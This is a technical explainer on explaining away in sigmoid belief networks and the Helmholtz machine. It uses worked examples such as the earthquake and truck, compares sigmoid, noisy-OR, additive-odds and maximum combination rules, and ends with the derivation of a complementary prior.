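# Explaining away in sigmoid belief networks, Helmholtz machines and wake-sleep training

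## Hidden causes, sigmoid belief networks and explaining away

When either of two causes could account for an observation, evidence that one occurred lowers the probability of the other, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. This is called explaining away. Many neural networks model data using hidden causes, and explaining away makes those causes depend on one another in ways that take a lot of computation to work out. Sigmoid belief networks, which date from 1992, have this problem. The Helmholtz machine of 1995 and its training method, the wake-sleep algorithm, avoid this computation by using a fast approximation that treats the hidden causes in a layer as independent. The approximation is wrong wherever explaining away occurs, and researchers have since studied how much the error harms what a network learns and how to reduce it.

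### Generative models, priors and posteriors

A generative model produces data by first drawing hidden causes at random and then drawing the data given those causes. In a model of medical diagnosis, the hidden causes could be diseases and the data symptoms. A hidden cause here is always an unobserved binary variable, either on or off. In a neural network it is called a hidden unit. Hidden causes need not be causes in the ordinary sense. Neal (1992), in *Connectionist learning of belief networks*, pointed out that the arrows in such a model express probabilities and need not match real influences, and that its units need not stand for anything a person would find meaningful.

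The prior is the probability of a setting of the hidden causes before any data arrive. The posterior is the probability of that setting given the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data under that setting, then rescales the products so that they sum to one over all settings. Suppose that 1% of patients have a certain disease, so its prior is 0.01, and that 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it have a fever. For a patient with a fever, the product is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for disease and 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 for no disease, so the posterior probability of disease is 0.009/0.108, or about 0.083.

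With several hidden causes, the posterior covers every combination of them. In a factorial distribution, the units are independent, so the probability of a combination is the product of the probabilities of each unit's state. *The ups and downs of backpropagation*, a set of lecture slides by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, gives the example of three units that are on with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The combination on, off, on has probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.096. Specifying a factorial distribution over N binary units takes N numbers, compared with 2ᴺ − 1 for an unrestricted distribution.

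The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution, Q, is from another, P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x) / P(x)]

The sum runs over all outcomes x. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so swapping the distributions can change its value. If Q is a fair coin and P is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, KL(Q‖P) is about 0.51 with natural logarithms, while KL(P‖Q) is about 0.37. In work on hidden causes, one distribution is usually the exact posterior and the other is an approximation to it that is easier to compute.

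### The sigmoid belief network

Neal wanted a network that could learn arbitrary distributions over binary vectors, as a Boltzmann machine can, but with less computation. (A Boltzmann machine is an older kind of network, with symmetric connections between binary units. Its learning procedure runs two simulations for each training case, one with the data fixed on the visible units and one with all units free.) He replaced the symmetric connections with one-way connections that form no loops, and the free-running simulation became unnecessary. In a sigmoid belief network, unit i turns on with a probability that depends only on its parents, the units with connections into it:

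p(sᵢ = 1 | parents) = σ(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here sⱼ is the state of parent j (0 or 1), wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from j to i, and bᵢ is the unit's bias, which is its input when all its parents are off. The logistic function σ turns the total input into a probability. An input of 0 gives 0.5, +5 gives 0.993 and −5 gives 0.007. A unit at the top of the network has no parents, so its bias alone sets its prior probability of being on, and a strongly negative bias makes it a rare cause.

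The probability of a complete state s, hidden and visible units together, is the product of these terms over all units:

P(s) = Πᵢ p(sᵢ | parents of i)

A unit contributes σ of its total input to the product if it is on, and one minus that if it is off. The same product defines belief networks in general. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, derived it from the chain rule of probability and stressed that it requires only the probability of each proposition given its parents, whereas a full table for n binary propositions has 2ⁿ entries. Because every factor is a proper probability, there is no normalising constant to estimate, which is why Neal could drop the second simulation. Neal also showed that, despite its one-way connections, a sigmoid belief network with 2ᵏ hidden units can approximate any distribution over k visible units as closely as one likes,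 though the bound is too large to be of much practical use.

Sampling from the top layer down is easy. Each top unit takes a random state according to its bias. These states determine the inputs to the next layer, whose units then take random states according to those inputs, and so on to the bottom. Each pass yields an exact, independent sample from the model.

Going upwards, from observed data v to hidden causes h, is harder. The posterior is P(h, v) divided by the sum of P(h′, v) over every possible setting h′ of the hidden units. The numerator is a single product, but the denominator has about a million terms for 20 hidden units and more than 10¹⁵⁰ for 500. Neal noted that the known exact methods either applied only to special forms of network or took exponential time in the worst case, so he used Gibbs sampling, which visits the hidden units one at a time and redraws each from its distribution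 given the current states of all the other units. Redrawing a unit requires the input that each child of that unit receives from its other parents. Inference is difficult because the probability of a cause depends in this way on what the rival causes are currently contributing.

If the simulation runs for long enough, it produces samples from the true posterior. Neal's learning rule needs such samples for every training case, so slow inference also makes learning slow. Hinton describes the procedure as very tedious for large, deep networks in *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?*

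The difficulty of inference depends on the direction of the network's arrows, even when the question is the same. In Neal's medical example, the task is to infer diseases from symptoms. If the symptoms are at the top of the network and the diseases at the bottom, one can fix the symptoms and sample the diseases in a single downward pass. The usual causal network has the diseases at the top, and inferring them from the symptoms then requires the full simulation.

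### Explaining away

The phrase "explaining away" comes from research on expert systems. In 1983 Kim and Pearl, in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, described a Mr. Holmes, whose neighbour phones to say she has heard a burglar alarm from the direction of his home. Driving home, he hears on the radio about an earthquake 200 miles away and remembers that an earthquake set off the alarm last time. A burglary now looks less likely, because the earthquake "explains away" the alarm. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent and are linked here only by their shared effect, so news of the earthquake would have had no bearing on burglary if it had come before any word of the alarm. Later authors usually credit the idea to Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning, and some also credit a 1986 paper by Max Henrion, but the wording was in print by 1983.

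Pearl's 1986 paper places this in a general account of when variables depend on each other. Suppose two variables are linked only through a third. If the third is their common cause, or a step in a chain from one to the other, fixing its value makes the outer two independent. If the third is their common effect, the outer two start out independent and may become dependent once the effect is observed. Indirect evidence of the effect can also make them dependent. Holmes never hears the alarm himself, but his neighbour's call, which is an effect of the alarm, makes the alarm's possible causes dependent.

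Observing a shared effect can make its causes positively or negatively dependent, and Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, worked out what decides the sign. They describe explaining away as reasoning in which confirming one cause reduces the need to invoke others, and note that confirming one cause can also make another more credible. Suppose two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together. If a patient has a bad reaction, learning that she took the first drug makes it more likely that she took the second. The sign depends on a property called product synergy, which is defined by comparing two products. The first is the probability of the effect with both causes present times its probability with neither. The second is the probability of the effect with the first cause alone times its probability with the second alone. Explaining away occurs when the first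 product is smaller. Wellman and Henrion also derived a version of Occam's razor for diagnosis, in which a search for likely diagnoses can often prune those that add a further cause once one cause accounts for the evidence.

Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, found that an unobserved third cause can reverse explaining away, so that evidence for one cause raises the probability of another. In their numerical example, evidence for cause a lowers the probability of cause b whether the third cause is known to be on or known to be off, but raises it when the third cause is unknown and equally likely to be on or off. Averaged over the third cause, the effect has probability 0.99 with both a and b, 0.5 with only one of them and 0.3 with neither, and the reversal occurs because 0.99 × 0.3 is larger than 0.5 × 0.5. In networks with many hidden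 units, explaining away between a given pair of causes is therefore common but not guaranteed, even if every pair competes when the remaining causes are held fixed.

### The earthquake and the truck

*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) illustrates explaining away with a sigmoid belief network of three units. One unit represents a house jumping, and the other two represent possible causes, an earthquake and a truck hitting the house. Each cause has a bias of −10, so it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely to be off than on. The jump unit has a bias of −20 and a weight of +20 from each cause, so its total input is −20 with neither cause on, 0 with one on, and +20 with both on.

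The posterior probability of each combination of causes is its prior probability times the probability that the house jumps given that combination, divided by the sum of these products over all four combinations. The sum is about 4.54 × 10⁻⁵.

| Earthquake | Truck | Prior | Probability of a jump | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.99991 | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.000045 |
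| on | off | 4.54 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 2.27 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.49995 |
| off | on | 4.54 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 2.27 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.49995 |
| on | on | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | almost 1 | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.000045 |

(The lecture slides show the same network with a posterior of .4999 for each single cause and .0001 for each of the other two combinations, which is rounded rather roughly.)

Nearly all the probability goes to the two combinations with exactly one cause. "Neither" has little probability because a jump without a cause is so improbable. "Both" has little probability because adding the second cause raises the jump's probability only from 0.5 to almost 1, which is far too little to offset the odds of about 22,000 to one against that cause occurring. "Neither" and "both" are exactly equally probable here because the weights and biases balance.

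The prior probability of an earthquake is 0.000045, and it rises to 0.5 once the house jumps. If someone then finds that a truck hit the house, the probability falls to about 0.00009, which is twice the prior but still negligible. If someone finds that no truck hit the house, it rises to 0.9999. Learning whether a truck hit the house therefore changes the probability of an earthquake, although the two events were independent before the jump was observed.

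No factorial distribution can match this posterior. Each cause has a posterior probability of 0.5, so if the two were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25 instead of 0.000045. Hinton, Osindero and Teh observe that the prior is factorial in a network with one hidden layer, so the dependence comes entirely from the data. A densely connected hidden layer with hundreds of units has a great many such dependencies, so its exact posterior cannot be computed by treating the units separately.

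### From belief networks to deep belief nets

In the 1980s, many artificial intelligence systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis and mineral exploration used collections of rules and handled uncertainty with improvised methods that were not probabilistic. According to slides by Hinton and colleagues, Pearl, David Heckerman, Steffen Lauritzen and others showed that probabilities worked better. Experts specified the structure and probabilities of these early belief networks and kept the connections sparse, which made exact inference possible. Neal's 1992 networks learned their weights from data and could have dense connections, but they relied on slow sampling. In 1995, Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton, Neal and Richard Zemel published the Helmholtz machine, which pairs the generative network with a second, bottom-up network for inference. The same year, Hinton, Dayan, Brendan Frey and Neal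 published the wake-sleep algorithm for training the two together. Deep belief nets followed in 2006, when Hinton and colleagues found a form of prior that cancels explaining away and used it to train a network with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights on images of handwritten digits.

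## How two causes compete for the same evidence

### The log odds of one hidden unit

Neal's formula for redrawing a hidden unit in Gibbs sampling multiplies the probability of the unit's state given its parents by the probability of each child's current state given all of that child's parents, including the unit being redrawn. The other factors in the network's joint probability are the same whether the unit is on or off, so they drop out.

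Dividing the product for "on" by the product for "off" gives the odds that unit i is on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

Lᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ + Σ_c log [ p(s_c | sᵢ = 1, other parents) / p(s_c | sᵢ = 0, other parents) ]

The first two terms are the unit's top-down input, which equals its log odds given its parents because σ(x) / (1 − σ(x)) = eˣ. In the last sum, each child adds the log of a ratio: the probability of its current state with unit i on, divided by the probability with unit i off. The sampler then turns the unit on with probability σ(Lᵢ). With natural logarithms, Lᵢ is measured in nats, and one nat of support multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

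A child's contribution depends on its other parents. Let a be the input that the child receives from its bias and from every parent except unit i, and let w be the weight from unit i to the child. The child then contributes

- log [σ(a + w) / σ(a)] if it is on,
- log [(1 − σ(a + w)) / (1 − σ(a))] if it is off.

Suppose the child is on and w is 4. If a is −6, unit i raises the child's probability of being on from 0.0025 to 0.12, so the child contributes 3.88 nats in favour of unit i. If a is +6, the other parents have already made the child almost certain to be on, so it contributes only about 0.002 nats. For any positive weight, a child that is on contributes between 0 and w nats, a child that is off contributes between −w and 0, and a determines the exact amount. A bottom-up calculation that uses only the data and one unit's weights therefore cannot give the right answer.

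The sampler needs a term for every child as well as the unit's own total input. In a Boltzmann machine, the total input is enough. Neal accepted the extra complexity and noted that the information is still available locally, provided that signals can travel both ways along the one-way connections. In *Mean Field Theory for Sigmoid Belief Networks*, Saul, Jaakkola and Jordan describe the same requirement using Pearl's term "Markov blanket", which covers a unit's parents, its children and its children's other parents. These other parents are the rival causes, and they belong to the blanket even though no connection joins them to the unit.

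The earthquake and the truck fit this rule. Each has a bias of −10, and the house has jumped. With the truck off, the jump contributes 19.31 nats to the earthquake, whose log odds come to 9.31. With the truck on, the jump contributes only 0.69 nats, and the log odds are −9.31. This is also why Gibbs sampling can be so slow. In the "earthquake only" state, the sampler changes either unit with a probability of about 0.00009 per visit, so if it visits the two units alternately, it stays there for about 11,000 visits on average before moving to "truck only". The two states are equally probable, but the sampler can only move between them through the improbable states "both" or "neither". Neal suggests simulated annealing to reach equilibrium sooner. The sampler starts with a flattened version of the distribution, in which improbable states come up more often, and gradually restores the original.

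### The term that couples the causes

The rule for one unit shows that causes interact, but it is easier to see how they interact from the posterior over all of them together. Take a network with a single hidden layer, so that the prior is factorial. (Other priors can add interactions of their own.) Write hᵢ for the state of hidden unit i and v_c for the observed value of child c, and let x_c be the child's total input, b_c + Σᵢ w_cᵢ hᵢ. The log posterior is then

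log P(h | v) = Σᵢ bᵢ hᵢ + Σ_c v_c x_c − Σ_c log(1 + exp(x_c)) + constant

The constant does not depend on the hidden units. The first sum comes from the prior and has a separate term for each cause. The second sum also splits into a separate term for each cause because the data are fixed, and each term measures how well that cause's weights match the data. Only the third sum combines several causes inside a single non-linear function. Without it, the posterior would be factorial, so each cause could be inferred on its own.

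Saul and colleagues call this term "peculiar to sigmoid belief networks". They contrast these networks with ones that have symmetric pairwise connections, such as Boltzmann machines, where the log probability is a polynomial in the states of the units and each term involves at most two units. The log probability of a sigmoid belief network does not have this form, and an equivalent network with symmetric connections would generally need interactions among many units at once.

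To see the sign of the interaction, let f(x) = log(1 + eˣ). This function is almost flat when x is very negative and rises with a slope close to 1 when x is large. Two causes with weights w₁ and w₂ to the same child have the coupling

J = −[f(a + w₁ + w₂) − f(a + w₁) − f(a + w₂) + f(a)]

where a is now the child's input with both causes off. J is the change in one cause's log odds when the other cause turns on. Because the slope of f keeps increasing, a second positive weight adds more to f when the first cause is already on, so the penalty for having both causes on exceeds the sum of the two separate penalties. J is then negative, and the causes compete. Two negative weights also give a negative J. If one weight is positive and the other negative, J is positive, and each cause makes the other more probable. In either case its size is less than that of the smaller weight.

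Wellman and Henrion's test for explaining away compares two products of probabilities and is equivalent to checking whether J is negative. In a sigmoid network, the ratio of the two products is the same whether the child is on or off.

The coupling term does not contain the data, so the coupling is equally strong whether the observed child is on or off. The child's value matters through the second sum, which determines how strongly each cause is favoured before the coupling applies. Observing the child creates the coupling, and until then the causes are independent. The probabilities of an unobserved child's two states always sum to 1, whatever the states of the causes, so the child contributes nothing to the posterior.

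### One pixel and two causes

In a simple example, a pixel has a bias of −2 and two possible causes, each with a weight of 4. With neither cause on, the pixel's input is −2 and its probability of being on is 0.119. Turning on one cause raises the input to +2 and the probability to 0.881, and turning on both raises them to +6 and 0.998.

If the pixel is on and the rival cause is off, the pixel adds log(0.881 / 0.119), or 2.0 nats, to a cause's log-odds. If the rival is on, the pixel adds only log(0.998 / 0.881), or 0.12 nats, because the rival already makes the pixel likely to be on. The coupling between the two causes is the change in this contribution, −1.88 nats.

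If the pixel is off, it counts against both causes. It contributes −2.0 nats when the rival is off and −3.88 when the rival is on, so the coupling is again −1.88. The penalty grows because one cause alone would turn the pixel on with probability 0.881, while two together would do so with probability 0.998, so adding the second cause cuts the chance of the pixel being off by a factor of 48. Causes that could turn on the same pixels therefore compete in a sigmoid network even when every pixel is off and there is nothing to explain.

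Couplings add over pixels. Two causes that share ten pixels of this kind have a total coupling of −18.8, about the same as the coupling between the earthquake and the truck. Suppose all ten pixels are on and each cause has a bias of −5. Each cause then has log odds of 15 if the other is off, so it is nearly certain to be on, and log odds of −3.76 if the other is on, a probability of about 0.02.

Changing the second cause's weight from 4 to −4 makes that cause turn the pixel off and reverses the sign of the coupling, which is now +1.88. If the pixel is on, it contributes 2.0 nats of evidence for the first cause when the second is off and 3.88 when the second is on, because something must have overcome the second cause's influence. Two features that overlap in many pixels can therefore compete in some and support each other in others, and the net effect depends on the sum of the couplings across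 pixels.

The strength of the coupling also depends on the pixel's bias. With weights of 4, the coupling is strongest, at −2.65, when the bias is −4. A single cause then gives the pixel a 0.5 probability of being on. At a bias of −10, neither cause alone makes much difference, and the coupling is only −0.12.

A third cause changes the coupling between the first two in the same way as a change of bias. In the original example, turning on a third cause with a weight of 4 raises the pixel's input by 4 and weakens the coupling from −1.88 to −0.12, because the third cause already explains the pixel well. The signs of the first two causes' weights determine the sign of the coupling, so the states of other causes cannot reverse it. The reversals that Druzdzel and Henrion found can occur only when a third cause is unknown and one averages over its states.

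### Noisy-OR

The sigmoid function is only one way to combine several causes into a probability for a pixel, and the choice affects when causes compete. Expert systems more often use noisy-OR, in which each active cause has an independent chance of turning the pixel on:

P(on) = 1 − (1 − q₀) Πⱼ (1 − qⱼ)^hⱼ

Here qⱼ is the probability that cause j, when present, turns the pixel on by itself, and q₀ is the probability that the "leak", meaning something outside the model, does so. The pixel stays off only if the leak and every active cause fail to turn it on. With θⱼ = −log(1 − qⱼ), the log probability of an off pixel is −θ₀ − Σⱼ θⱼ hⱼ, which has a separate term for each cause. An off pixel therefore lowers the probability of its causes without coupling them. The log probability of an on pixel is log(1 − exp(−θ₀ − Σⱼ θⱼ hⱼ)), which does not separate into one term per cause, so the causes compete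 to explain the pixel.

Jaakkola and Jordan (1999), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, show how much this asymmetry matters in practice. QMR-DT is a diagnostic network that links about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings by noisy-OR. One can multiply negative findings into each disease's prior separately, in time proportional to the number of findings and diseases involved. But the time needed for exact inference grows exponentially with the number of positive findings, and the best exact methods could handle only about 20. The difficult cases Jaakkola and Jordan studied had a median of 36 positive findings and a maximum of 61. They estimated that Quickscore, an exact algorithm designed for this network, would take an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time. A sigmoid network has no comparable shortcut for negative findings, because its off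 units couple their causes as strongly as its on units do.

In the usual noisy-OR network every θ is positive, so a cause can only turn a pixel on. Neal relaxed this by allowing negative weights as long as a unit's total input can never be negative. For example, a unit with a bias of 20 and two weights of −10 must be off if both its parents are on, and is almost certain to be on otherwise. Observing that the unit is on therefore rules out both parents being on.

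Saund (1995), in *A Multiple Cause Mixture Model for Unsupervised Learning*, used a noisy-OR rule without a leak and let hidden units take any value between 0 and 1. In one of his examples, the first two of three pixels are on and the third is off. If the only available cause turns on all three pixels, its best value is about 0.67, a compromise between the two pixels it predicts correctly and the one it gets wrong. If a second cause that turns on only the first two pixels is added, it takes the value 1 and the first cause falls to 0, even though the first cause's weights and the data are unchanged. Saund tried to calculate such values in a single feedforward pass, but they were too inaccurate for the network to learn the underlying causes, so he optimised them jointly, which usually took fewer than five iterations. *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation*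 (2023) makes a similar objection to a later method whose single pass selects every cause consistent with the data.

### Adding odds and taking the maximum

Dayan and Zemel (1995), in *Competition and Multiple Cause Models*, proposed a rule that they describe as more competitive than noisy-OR but more cooperative than a mixture of experts, in which exactly one cause generates each output. In their rule the odds contributed by the active causes add up:

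P(on) = O / (1 + O), with O = o₀ + Σⱼ oⱼ hⱼ

Here oⱼ is the odds contributed by cause j, and o₀ is a background term included to make the rule comparable with the others. This rule adds odds, whereas a sigmoid unit multiplies them. Two causes that each contribute odds of 7 give odds of 14 when added, a probability of 0.93, and odds of 49 when multiplied, a probability of 0.98. Under the additive rule, when one cause contributes large odds, a weaker one raises the probability only slightly.

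Lücke and Sahani (2008), in *Maximal Causes for Non-linear Component Extraction*, took this to its limit. In their model the strongest active cause alone determines the pixel:

W = max over j of (hⱼ Wⱼ)

The largest W among the active causes is the effective weight on the pixel, and the other active causes have no influence on it. This rule was meant for sounds that mask one another and objects that block one another from view. The maximum does not model occlusion exactly, because the nearest object determines the pixel however bright it is, but it is always closer than a sum.

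One can compare the four rules by giving them all the same pixel, which is on with probability 0.119 when no cause is active and 0.881 when one is. The rules then differ only in how they treat the pixel when both causes are active. For the maximum rule, the table uses a binary pixel whose probability of being on is the highest that any active cause gives it.

| Rule | P(on), both causes | On pixel: support with rival off / on | Coupling | Off pixel: support with rival off / on | Coupling |
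|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.998 | 2.0 / 0.12 | −1.88 | −2.0 / −3.88 | −1.88 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.984 | 2.0 / 0.11 | −1.89 | −2.0 / −2.0 | 0 |
| Adding odds | 0.936 | 2.0 / 0.06 | −1.94 | −2.0 / −0.62 | +1.38 |
| Maximum | 0.881 | 2.0 / 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 / 0 | +2.0 |

Two causes compete for an on pixel to nearly the same degree under all four rules, because one cause already explains most of it. The rules differ much more when the pixel is off. Under the sigmoid rule, a second cause makes the wrong prediction considerably worse. Under noisy-OR, it adds the same penalty as the first. Under the maximum rule, it adds no penalty, so the causes support each other over off pixels. Lücke and Sahani call a rule competitive when the larger weights dominate the value of a pixel, and by that standard their maximum rule is the extreme case. But a rule that is more competitive in this sense doesn't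 necessarily make the causes compete more strongly in the posterior for every image. Because an off pixel already counts against both causes, the coupling it creates between them matters mainly when other pixels strongly favour them.

The maximum rule is easier to understand with pixels that have a range of brightnesses, as in Lücke and Sahani's work. Their pixels take whole-number values from a Poisson distribution with mean W. Suppose that two causes each have a weight of 10 on a pixel whose observed brightness is 10. Under the maximum rule, once one cause is on, adding the second doesn't change the predicted brightness, so the pixel provides no evidence for or against the second cause. If the weights were added, the second cause would raise the predicted brightness to 20, and the pixel would count against it by 3.07 nats. If the observed brightness were 20, the pixel would favour the second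 cause by 3.86 nats under the sum rule, but would still provide no evidence under the maximum rule. Which rule is right depends on whether the effects of overlapping causes add up in the data.

To make learning possible, Lücke and Sahani replaced the maximum with a smooth approximation, (Σⱼ (hⱼ Wⱼ)^ρ)^(1/ρ), and took the limit as ρ grows. The formula is an ordinary sum at ρ = 1 and approaches winner-take-all as ρ increases. For two active causes with weights of 10, it gives 20 at ρ = 1, about 14.1 at ρ = 2 and about 10.7 at ρ = 10.

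Unlike a sigmoid network, these alternatives in their usual forms have no causes that turn pixels off. Saund argued that the usual way of including such causes, which is to add positive and negative influences before applying a sigmoid, is a weakness. One cause's correct prediction can cancel another's wrong one without harming the overall prediction, so training does little to push a cause's influence towards zero on pixels it does not explain. This is how the mutual support between weights of opposite sign affects learning. For data in which causes produce both black and white pixels, Saund designed a rule that treats each cause's influence as a vote between −1 and +1 and divides the total by the strength of the votes cast. Equally strong votes for black and white then produce an uncertain prediction, which incurs an error whichever colour the pixel is.

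## How priors and the layer above change the competition

The prior also affects how causes compete. Negative biases make each cause unlikely to be active, so few are on at once. Units in a higher layer can make causes dependent before any data are observed, and in one arrangement this dependence exactly cancels explaining away.

### The cost of an active cause

A cause with a bias of −5 needs more than 5 nats of support from the data before it is more likely to be on than off. Hinton describes a way he and Zemel developed to treat this in terms of code length. A sender transmits an image v by first sending the states of the hidden causes and then sending the pixels in a code based on what those causes predict. An efficient code uses a length of −log p for an outcome of probability p, so sending the image with a setting h of the causes takes a total length of −log P(h) − log P(v | h). The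 setting with the shortest total length is also the most probable one given the image.

Causes that explain each other away can still be likely to occur together if their biases are high enough. Suppose the earthquake and the truck each had a bias of 0 instead of −10, so that each happened half the time. Once the house jumps, the posterior probability is 0.5 for both causes together and 0.25 for each cause alone, so both together is the most probable combination. The causes still compete, since learning that the truck hit the house lowers the probability of an earthquake from 0.75 to 0.67. With the original biases, adding a second cause lowers the log prior probability by 10 nats, which makes both together much less probable than either alone. Hinton and colleagues therefore call it "wasteful" to turn on both.

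In general, competing causes can reduce an on pixel's support for a cause almost to zero but cannot make it negative. Only pixels that are off or the cause's own bias can turn the cause off.

In this example, ten pixels are all on, each with a bias of −2. Five identical causes, each with a bias of −5, connect to every pixel with a weight of 4. The table gives negative log probabilities in nats, omitting a constant 0.03 from every row.

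| Active causes | Cost of the pixels | Cost of the causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.27 | 0 | 21.27 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 5 | 6.27 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 10 | 10.02 |
| 3 | less than 0.01 | 15 | 15.00 |

The posterior probability that exactly one cause is on is 0.955, and nearly all the remaining probability is for exactly two. If the causes had biases of 0, an average of 2.8 of the five would be on, slightly more than the 2.5 expected before seeing the image.

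Negative biases without competition fail in a different way. Suppose a calculation kept the biases of −5 but scored each cause as if its rivals were off. Every cause would have log odds of 20 − 5 = 15, and all five would almost certainly turn on. Making the biases more negative would not reliably turn on exactly one cause, because all five would still have equal scores. If they turn on independently with equal probability, the chance that exactly one is on is at most 0.41.

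Together, the two effects favour the set of causes with the highest prior probability among those that account for the image. Suppose cause A turns on the first ten of twenty pixels, B the last ten and C all twenty, with the same weights and biases as before. If every pixel is on, the negative log joint probability of the causes and image is 7.5 nats with C alone active and 12.5 with A and B active. If only the first ten are on, it is 7.5 with A alone and 27.5 with C alone, because C predicts the other ten wrongly. But the bias must not be too negative. In the five-cause example, a bias of −25 would lower the log probability by more than the 20 nats that the first active cause adds, so most probably no cause would turn on.

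### A parent shared by two causes

So far the causes have been independent before any data arrive. Now suppose that two causes have the same parent in the layer above. The parent is on half the time, and each cause is on with probability 0.9 when the parent is on and 0.1 when it is off. The prior probability that both causes are on is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41, and the probability that both are off is the same. Each of the two mixed combinations has probability 0.09. The prior therefore couples the causes by

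log [(0.41 × 0.41) / (0.09 × 0.09)] = +3.03 nats

Each cause has a prior probability of 0.5, which becomes 0.82 if the other cause is on and 0.18 if it is off.

The couplings from the prior and from the pixels add. The next table combines this prior with shared pixels like the earlier ones, each with a bias of −2 and a weight of 4 from each cause. All the pixels are on.

| Shared pixels | Net coupling | P(first cause on), second off | P(first cause on), second on |
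|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.03 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 1 | +1.16 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 2 | −0.72 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

With one shared pixel, the parent's positive coupling outweighs the pixel's coupling of −1.88, so each cause still makes the other more probable. Two shared pixels contribute −3.75, and the causes compete. A stronger parent, which gives each cause a probability of 0.99 when the parent is on and 0.01 when it is off, would couple them by +7.80 and outweigh four shared pixels but not five. If a parent instead turns one cause on and the other off, the prior coupling is negative and adds to the competition from the pixels.

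The prior couples the causes only while their parent's state is unknown. Once the parent's state is known, a single shared pixel makes the causes compete. A Gibbs sampler holds the parent fixed when it redraws a cause, so it always uses the negative coupling from the pixels. The positive coupling from the prior appears only over several steps, as the parent and its causes change together.

### Competition between whole explanations

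In a network with several layers, shared parents can bind small features into larger ones, which then compete as wholes. *An Hierarchical Model of Visual Rivalry* (Dayan, 1996) uses such a network to model binocular rivalry, in which a person whose eyes see different scenes perceives first one and then the other. The percept changes only slowly even when an experimenter rapidly swaps the two images between the eyes, which suggests that the competition is largely between interpretations. Early theories instead attributed rivalry to competition between the eyes, with the visual system ignoring input from one of them.

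The data in Dayan's model are two 8 × 8 grids of pixels, one for each eye. Above them are three layers of hidden units, and every hidden unit generates patterns in both eyes. Units in the lowest layer represent half-bars, such as the top half of a vertical bar. Units in the middle layer represent whole bars, and units in the top layer represent horizontal or vertical orientation. A whole-bar unit has no direct connections to pixels but raises the probability of its two half-bar units, so it is a shared parent of the kind described above. The units use a variant of the normal distribution function instead of the logistic function. Dayan takes activity in the top layer as the model's percept.

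Dayan performed inference with a factorial distribution over all the hidden units, adjusting its probabilities by gradient descent separately for each input. When one eye sees horizontal bars and the other vertical bars, gradient descent settles on one of two equally good solutions. Half-bar units compete directly only in the quadrant where the bars cross. Outside it, the half-bars of both orientations must stay on to account for the pixels. When the horizontal half-bars win the contested quadrant, both halves of each horizontal bar are active, which is improbable without the whole-bar unit. Dayan gives a probability of 0.1 that the whole-bar unit is off in this situation. The whole-bar units therefore turn on, followed by the unit for horizontal bars in general.

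Gradient descent alone would stay at whichever solution it reached first. To make the percept alternate, Dayan added a fatigue process to the half-bar units. The model then reproduced several experimental results:

- Raising the contrast in both eyes made the alternation faster.
- Raising it in one eye shortened the periods when that eye's image was suppressed much more than it lengthened the periods when the image was dominant.
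- Some binocular units alternated with the percept, while others, such as those for the uncontested half-bars, hardly changed. Leopold and Logothetis had found both kinds of neuron in monkeys.
- Units in the upper layers remained weakly active while their image was suppressed, as did many of the monkeys' neurons.

The model does not fully fit the experimental findings. Only its lowest hidden layer has units whose activity does not follow the percept, but in the monkeys more than half the neurons in V4, a later visual area, behaved this way. A few neurons fired more when their preferred image was suppressed, and the model has no such units. Dayan suggested that a richer model would develop some to account for parts of the suppressed image that the dominant explanation misses. The model also switches deterministically, whereas people and monkeys switch at irregular intervals. The probabilistic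 model itself accounts for the two rival solutions, but the switching between them depends on the added fatigue. Dayan also noted that the recognition network of a stochastic Helmholtz machine would be unsuitable for this task, because it works only from the bottom up and cannot combine the image with information from higher layers.

### A prior that cancels explaining away

The shared-parent example suggests choosing a prior whose coupling is exactly opposite to the one the data create. Hinton and colleagues call this a complementary prior. Hinton joked that such priors seem about as likely to exist as Father Christmas, but for a sigmoid network the derivation is short. With one hidden layer, the probability of the data given the causes is

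P(v | h) = Π_c exp(v_c x_c) / (1 + exp(x_c))

where x_c is again the total input to pixel c. Only the denominators couple the causes. A complementary prior contains the same factors in its numerator:

P(h) ∝ Πᵢ exp(aᵢ hᵢ) × Π_c (1 + exp(x_c))

The numbers aᵢ are free and act as biases for the hidden units. When Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, the factors 1 + exp(x_c) cancel. The remaining terms each involve only one cause, so the posterior is factorial:

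P(hᵢ = 1 | v) = σ(aᵢ + Σ_c w_cᵢ v_c)

A single bottom-up pass, using the generative weights in reverse, now gives the exact posterior. The sum over pixels already includes both the likelihood and the prior's correction for explaining away.

For the pixel with a bias of −2 and two causes with weights of 4, setting both aᵢ to −4 gives the following probabilities.

| Active causes | Prior | P(pixel on) | Product |
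|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.719 | 0.119 | 0.0857 |
| First only | 0.097 | 0.881 | 0.0857 |
| Second only | 0.097 | 0.881 | 0.0857 |
| Both | 0.086 | 0.998 | 0.0857 |

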